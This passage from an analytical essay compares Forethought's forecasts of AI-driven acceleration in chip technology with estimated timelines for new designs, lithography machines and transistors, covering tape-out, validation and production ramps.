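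Even then, the six months for making the first chips and the 13.5 months of lifetime tests stay the same. Together they take almost half the time after circuit design. Much better AI might shorten them by inventing faster machines or by predicting how devices age, but somebody would still have to build the machines and check the predictions.

Forethought relies on a similar argument. It expects AI to automate the fastest parts of AI development first, and the resulting progress to shorten the slower parts. It also considers whether factories could eventually make chips in a day, but presents this as reasoning about theoretical limits rather than a forecast.

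### Months or a decade

Forethought's estimate of many months for chip technology and the figure of 10.5 years for a new transistor mostly describe different things, so they conflict less than they appear to. Forethought's estimate does, however, include research at TSMC and ASML as well as at Nvidia.

Forethought measures the lag between finished research and the point where AI benefits from it. It argues that factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but that AI benefits only when there are enough of the new chips. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months. If the number of chips grows at that rate, it takes about a year to make as many as already exist. This lag excludes the research itself, which takes up most of the path for a new transistor.

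The table separates the choice of clock from the kind of hardware, using the middle case with AI.

| Kind | Whole path (months) | From tape-out to full volume (months) |
|---|---|---|
| New digital design | 44.5 | 24 |
| New computing method | 65 | 24 |
| Added layer | 105.5 | 36 |
| New transistor | 125.9 | 36 |

The longest time is more than five times the shortest. On the short clock, a new transistor takes 1.5 times as long as a new design. For a new design, the long clock is 1.9 times the short one. Changing both the hardware and the clock increases the time by much more than these two factors combined, because the long clock includes discovery, device design and process integration, which a new design skips.

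Two years from tape-out to full volume is still longer than Forethought's estimate, but that includes a year and a half for validation and the production ramp, and an experienced company can be faster. Nvidia's Rubin systems began reaching customers ten months after tape-out. Many months is a reasonable estimate for new designs from established companies.

It is less reasonable for lithography. Forethought acknowledges that ASML's improvements take longer than chip designs, because workers have to build the new machines and install them in factories. For example, ASML shipped the first High-NA machine to Intel for research in December 2023, and the first commercial one passed its acceptance tests at Intel in December 2025, according to Always Be Curious. Those two years don't include ASML's earlier development work or the time until the machine makes chips in volume.

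Forethought replies that slow components matter less if they contribute only a small part of progress, and it considers chip design and ASML's research more important than basic materials science. This answers the objection well for materials science, since companies can keep improving designs for years while they wait for a new channel material. It does not answer the objection about lithography, because Forethought counts ASML's research among the main sources of progress. The MoS2 result does limit that objection, by showing that a new material does not always need a new machine.

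Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) also estimates how much AI could speed up chip progress, but its figures measure improvement in computing power per dollar instead of project length. People interviewed about chip design thought that an AI limited to chip design but 100 times as fast as human designers might improve computing power per dollar by 1.5 to 4 times in a year, which would make hardware progress two to four times as fast. A perfect design for a graphics processor might improve computing power per dollar by 10 to 100 times or more. If that took two years, progress would be 4 to 14 times as fast.

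Forethought calls the initial speedup for chip technology highly uncertain. These estimates are compatible with the much smaller speedups for a whole project, because a company can release a far better chip on the same date. Other kinds of chip research would add to the gain, but Forethought expects their effect to be limited by the time it takes to build new machines and factories.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) makes a related estimate of whether progress would keep getting faster. The estimate depends on how many times chip technology doubles in quality when total research effort doubles. If the number is more than one, each doubling arrives sooner than the last. Past data suggest about five. Forethought reduces this to three to count only thinking, which it assumes makes up 60% of the research inputs. It then doubles the figure because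 better chips also allow companies to train more capable AI, and lowers the result to about four because the easiest improvements come first. It concludes that, leaving aside limits such as regulation, there is roughly a 65% chance that AI improving chip technology would be enough to sustain acceleration.

The estimate could be right even if a new transistor takes a decade to reach data centers, because it describes how much progress a given amount of research produces. A long lag delays that progress without making it smaller. If better designs on existing processes provide most of the gains, the acceleration could show up within a few years. But if it depends on new transistors, the first complete cycle from laboratory to data center would take more than seven years even in the high case.
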